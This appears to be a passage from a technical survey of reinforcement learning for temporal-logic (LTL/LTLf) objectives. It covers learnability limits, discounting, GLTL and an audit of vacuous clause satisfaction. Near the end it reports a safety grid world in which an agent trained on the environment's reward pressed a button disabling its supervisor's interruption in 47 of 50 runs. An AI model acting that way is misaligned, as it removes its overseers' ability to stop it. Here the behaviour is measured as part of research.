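Yang, Littman and Carbin (2022), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, showed that a PAC-MDP algorithm exists for a formula on infinite traces exactly when the formula is *finitary*, which means that for some number H, the first H labels always determine whether a trace satisfies it. For example, key ∧ X door is finitary with H = 2, but F door is not, because door can first appear after any number of steps. The running formula and the four common patterns (visit in order, visit in any order, avoid until, respond) aren't finitary either.

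### What this means for finite traces

These theorems are about infinite traces, but they carry over to LTLf if every episode lasts exactly H moves. The first H + 1 labels then determine whether the trace satisfies any LTLf formula. F door, for example, means "be at the door at some point within H moves". So every LTLf task with a fixed episode length is learnable.

The time limit helps because any difference between the platforms that matters within the limit is large enough to find by testing. With H = 100, a platform that drops the agent with probability 0.00000005 per step is almost as good as one that never does. The wrong choice lowers the satisfaction probability by 5 percentage points only if δ is at least about 0.0005, and an agent testing a platform with δ = 0.0005 falls after 2,000 steps on average.

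A similar argument works for any environment with a finite set S of states. If every estimated transition probability is off by at most d, the estimated satisfaction probability of any policy is off by at most H × |S| × d / 2. With H = 100 moves and |S| = 10 states, estimates accurate to 0.0001 keep this error to at most 5 percentage points. The bound doesn't depend on the true probabilities, but longer episodes need more accurate estimates.

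If the episode instead lasts until the agent reaches the door, every successful trace is finite but can be arbitrarily long. The agent then faces the infinite-trace version of F door, so the two-door example applies. Finite traces alone therefore don't make an LTLf task learnable.

Unlimited length isn't always a problem, though. If every episode has a known 1% chance of ending after each step, there is no maximum length, but only about 0.004% of episodes last more than 1,000 steps. An algorithm can therefore treat 1,000 steps as the limit and lose almost nothing. The designer needs to know a time by which the outcome is almost certain.

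### How discounting changes the goal

Most of the methods in earlier sections maximise discounted reward, which can favour a policy other than the one most likely to satisfy the formula. Suppose a slow route to the door succeeds 90% of the time and earns its reward after 20 steps, while a fast route succeeds 60% of the time and earns its reward after 2 steps. With γ = 0.95, the slow route has a discounted value of 0.9 × 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.32 and the fast route 0.6 × 0.95² ≈ 0.54. An optimal agent therefore takes the fast route, even though it fails 40% of the time. The slow route has the higher value only if γ is above about 0.978.

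No single discount factor is high enough for every environment. Alur and colleagues prove that, for some sets of states, actions and labels, every discounted reward machine for F door selects the wrong policy under some transition probabilities. For any discount factor γ, the reliable route can be so slow that it earns less discounted reward than a faster but less reliable one. The proof doesn't assume that the machine is finite, so it covers rewards that depend on the history in any way.

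Some published translations from LTL to rewards give the right policy if a parameter such as γ is close enough to 1. But how close depends on the transition probabilities, so the designer can only pick a high value and hope it's enough.

This doesn't contradict the proofs by Brafman and colleagues or Toro Icarte and colleagues. In their theorems, an optimal policy is one with the highest discounted return, and the automaton gives the agent enough memory to find it. The theorems don't show that this policy also maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula. With a fixed episode length, a designer can avoid the conflict by setting γ = 1 and giving a reward of 1 at the end of each successful episode, because the expected return then equals the satisfaction probability. The agent may need a clock in its state, and it gets no extra reward for finishing early.

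Another solution is to change the logic. Littman and colleagues proposed geometric linear temporal logic (GLTL), in which every temporal operator expires with a fixed probability at each step. If "eventually" expires with probability 0.05 per step, the slow route satisfies "eventually door" with probability 0.9 × 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.32, the same number as before. A discounted return can therefore equal the exact probability of satisfying a task with a random deadline.

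GLTL also makes the choice of platform learnable. If "always" expires with probability 0.1 per step, an agent on A satisfies the formula with probability 1 and an agent on B with probability 0.999, so choosing B hardly matters. But the agent now has to avoid lava for only about ten steps on average. A designer who wants a robot to be safe for a year would need a much lower expiry probability, and the agent would again need very accurate estimates to learn which platform is better.

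Littman and colleagues also show why ordinary penalties are a poor replacement for a formula. In their example, an agent can reach its goal by crossing one bad cell, or it can take a route that avoids that cell but leaves it stuck in another bad cell with probability p. The task is to reach the goal without entering a bad cell, so only the second route can succeed. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, γ is 0.8, and every step in a bad cell brings the same penalty. With p = 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 makes the agent take the second route. With p = 0.3, no penalty does, because a stuck agent receives the penalty at every step. An automaton solves this by recording that the agent has already entered a bad cell, so a program can apply the penalty just once.

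### Guarantees that need more knowledge

The impossibility results apply when transition probabilities can be arbitrarily small. Alur and colleagues list several algorithms that have PAC guarantees but assume the designer knows more about the environment.

Some algorithms must be given the smallest positive transition probability. Suppose the designer knows that a platform either always holds or gives way with probability at least 0.01 per step. An unreliable platform then survives 299 steps with probability below 5%, so a test of that length gives good evidence of whether the platform always holds. Another algorithm must be given the possible transitions, but not their probabilities. A shield needs the same kind of information, and in the example this information immediately shows which platform can fail.

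*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) introduces the *ε-recurrence time*, which measures how quickly a policy converges to satisfying the objective in the limit. The algorithm needs a number of samples polynomial in the relevant parameters, including the recurrence time. This is compatible with the impossibility results because the recurrence time depends on the transition probabilities, and a PAC-MDP guarantee does not allow N to depend on them.

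All these assumptions are difficult to check on a real robot. If the designer assumes that every possible outcome has a probability of at least one in a hundred, but a motor might fail once in a million moves, the guarantee doesn't apply. But realistic environments need not resemble the two platforms. Alur and colleagues observe that existing algorithms work well in practice, even with continuous states, and suggest that realistic environments may have extra structure that makes learning possible.

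### Satisfying a clause without ever needing it

Even a policy that satisfies its formula with probability 1 may not do what the designer had in mind. An audit by Bacchiani illustrates this with *FrozenLake*, a standard grid world in which an agent crosses a frozen lake without falling into holes. The task is

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset)

The last clause requires the agent to visit a reset cell after any visit to an activation cell, labelled act. One path visits act and later reset, while another avoids act. Both reach the goal in eight moves, satisfy the formula and earn the same reward, but the second path gives no evidence that the agent would visit reset after visiting act.

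The audit tells the two apart by checking whether the trace would still satisfy the formula if reset were impossible. Replacing reset with *false* turns the last clause into G ¬act. The path that avoids act satisfies this new formula, so it never needed the reset, while the path through act violates it, so its visit to reset was necessary.

The *vacuity score* of a policy is the proportion of its successful traces on which the audited part of the formula was unnecessary in this sense. If 80 of 100 successful traces avoid act, the score for reset is 0.8. A policy that never satisfies the formula has no score.

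The test is less useful for the running task, F(key ∧ F door) ∧ G ¬lava. The audit would make the formula harder to satisfy by replacing key or door with *false*, or lava with *true*. Each replacement makes the whole formula false, so the vacuity score is 0 for every successful policy, even on a map without lava. Bacchiani treats a formula's essential parts as sanity checks rather than ordinary evidence. The score is most informative for conditional clauses, such as the "respond" pattern.

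A high vacuity score may also be unavoidable. If the map has no route through act, every successful policy has a score of 1. The audit therefore computes an *environmental floor*, the lowest vacuity score of any policy that satisfies the formula with at least a given probability. In FrozenLake the floor is 0 because there is a path through act and reset.

### Does the training method matter?

Bacchiani trained FrozenLake agents with three kinds of reward: the environment's own reward, a reward only for satisfying the formula, and that reward plus potential-based shaping. There were 50 runs for each. The audit then compared each policy's vacuity score with the average score of other learned policies that had similar satisfaction probabilities and returns:

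| Training reward | Average difference in vacuity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Environment's own reward | −0.073 | −0.190 to 0.033 |
| Satisfying the formula | +0.237 | 0.145 to 0.325 |
| Satisfying the formula, with shaping | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 |

Agents rewarded only for satisfying the formula were more likely to avoid the reset clause, while those with shaping were more likely to use it. Several policies are equally good here, and the training method can affect which of them the agent finds. The shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal. It gives all successful endings one potential and all failures a lower one, so it only widens the gap between success and failure. Bacchiani repeated the experiment with other learning rates, reward sizes and a second learning algorithm, but this effect comes from only one small map.

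The full audit covers six situations, or *regimes*, that a satisfaction probability and a return don't distinguish:

| Regime | What the audit finds | Example | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched excess | equally successful policies rely on a clause to different degrees, depending on the training method | FrozenLake | test situations that trigger the clause |
| Invariance | the clause plays the same role whatever the training method | a taxi that never triggers its maintenance rule | don't credit the training method |
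| Attenuation | the clause's role varies between runs, but not with the training method | an office robot that can fetch coffee or mail first | don't attribute the variation to the training method |
| Reward/satisfaction trade-off | the environment's reward and the formula favour different policies | a button that disables interruption | revise the reward, the formula or the required satisfaction level |
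| Learnability or stability split | some training methods find a satisfying policy less reliably or not at all | a grid with colours to visit in order | change the training method or train longer |
| Ablation hazard | removing part of the formula isn't a valid test of its influence | published task formulas | design a different test |

The interruption example comes from a set of grid worlds for studying AI safety. The agent should reach a goal without pressing a button that would stop a supervisor from interrupting it. It pressed the button in 47 of 50 runs with the environment's own reward, and never with either reward based on the formula. With the formula-based rewards, it satisfied the formula half the time, which is the maximum because interruptions are random.

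The reward's effect on learning was especially clear in two grids from the original work on shielding. In one, all 28 runs with shaping produced a satisfying policy, but no run with either of the other rewards did, even in tests with a million episodes or more. In the other, all 11 runs with shaping succeeded and none with the other rewards did. The formula was the same each time, so a failed run doesn't show that a formula can't be satisfied. In a third environment, where drinking whisky makes the agent's later actions unreliable, the environment's own reward produced a satisfying policy in only 27 of 50 runs, but longer training fixed this.

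One recommendation for matched excess, to prefer or retrain towards the policy that uses the clause, can't be right for every clause. Under G(spill → F clean), a robot that never spills anything is better than one that spills and cleans up. The designer should still test what the robot does after someone else causes a spill, because its training may never have included one.

### Removing a clause and training again

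Bacchiani proves that removing a clause, training again and comparing the policies can fail to show whether the clause influenced training. If every trace that satisfies the original formula also satisfies the weaker one, as is always true when the designer removes a clause, then any policy that satisfies the original with probability 1 also satisfies the weaker one with probability 1. Such a policy is optimal for both formulas, so an agent might learn it in both cases.

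In FrozenLake, the path that avoids act is optimal with or without the reset clause, so the clause isn't shown to be useless if both agents take that path. If they take different paths, Bacchiani argues, the difference may only reflect which of several equally good policies each agent happened to find. This objection is serious when there are only a few runs, but a consistent difference across many runs per formula is still evidence that the clause has an effect, provided only the formula has changed. The theorem shows that the two formulas can share an optimal policy, not that all their optimal policies are the same.

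Another problem with smaller changes to a formula is that two of them can have the same effect. In G(act → F reset), replacing act with *false* and replacing reset with *true* both make the clause true on every trace, so no comparison can determine which part mattered. Bacchiani checked for such collisions in 173 published specifications, 149 from DeepLTL and 24 from work on reward machines. Of the 4,526 parts that could be changed, 3,482 collided with another change, 1,297 were parts the formula couldn't do without, and some were both. Only 631, or 14%, passed the automatic checks. These figures may overstate the problem for a designer who only wants to know whether a whole clause matters. Removing all of G(act → F reset) also collides with changing its parts, but that doesn't affect the designer's question.

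In the corrected experiment, one formula required FrozenLake agents to visit act and the other forbade it, with the same task reward available under both. The agents learned their task in all 50 runs with each formula, and the two groups visited clearly different cells. The squared maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the difference between two distributions, was 0.618, compared with a threshold of 0.026 for differences due to chance. This confirms that the measurement can detect an influence on training. But agents that learn opposite tasks are bound to behave differently, so the experiment doesn't show whether the original reset clause influenced anything.

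All the audited environments are small and finite, because the audit computes optimal policies, satisfaction probabilities and environmental floors exactly. It uses tabular learning, so the results may not carry over to neural networks or continuous control. In larger environments, one could still estimate the vacuity score by evaluating the formula on sampled episodes, provided the labels are correct. The environmental floor would be harder to estimate, because it is a minimum over all sufficiently successful policies, including those that no agent has learned. Bacchiani had to write formulas for benchmarks that came without one, so the audit can't show how common each regime is in practice.
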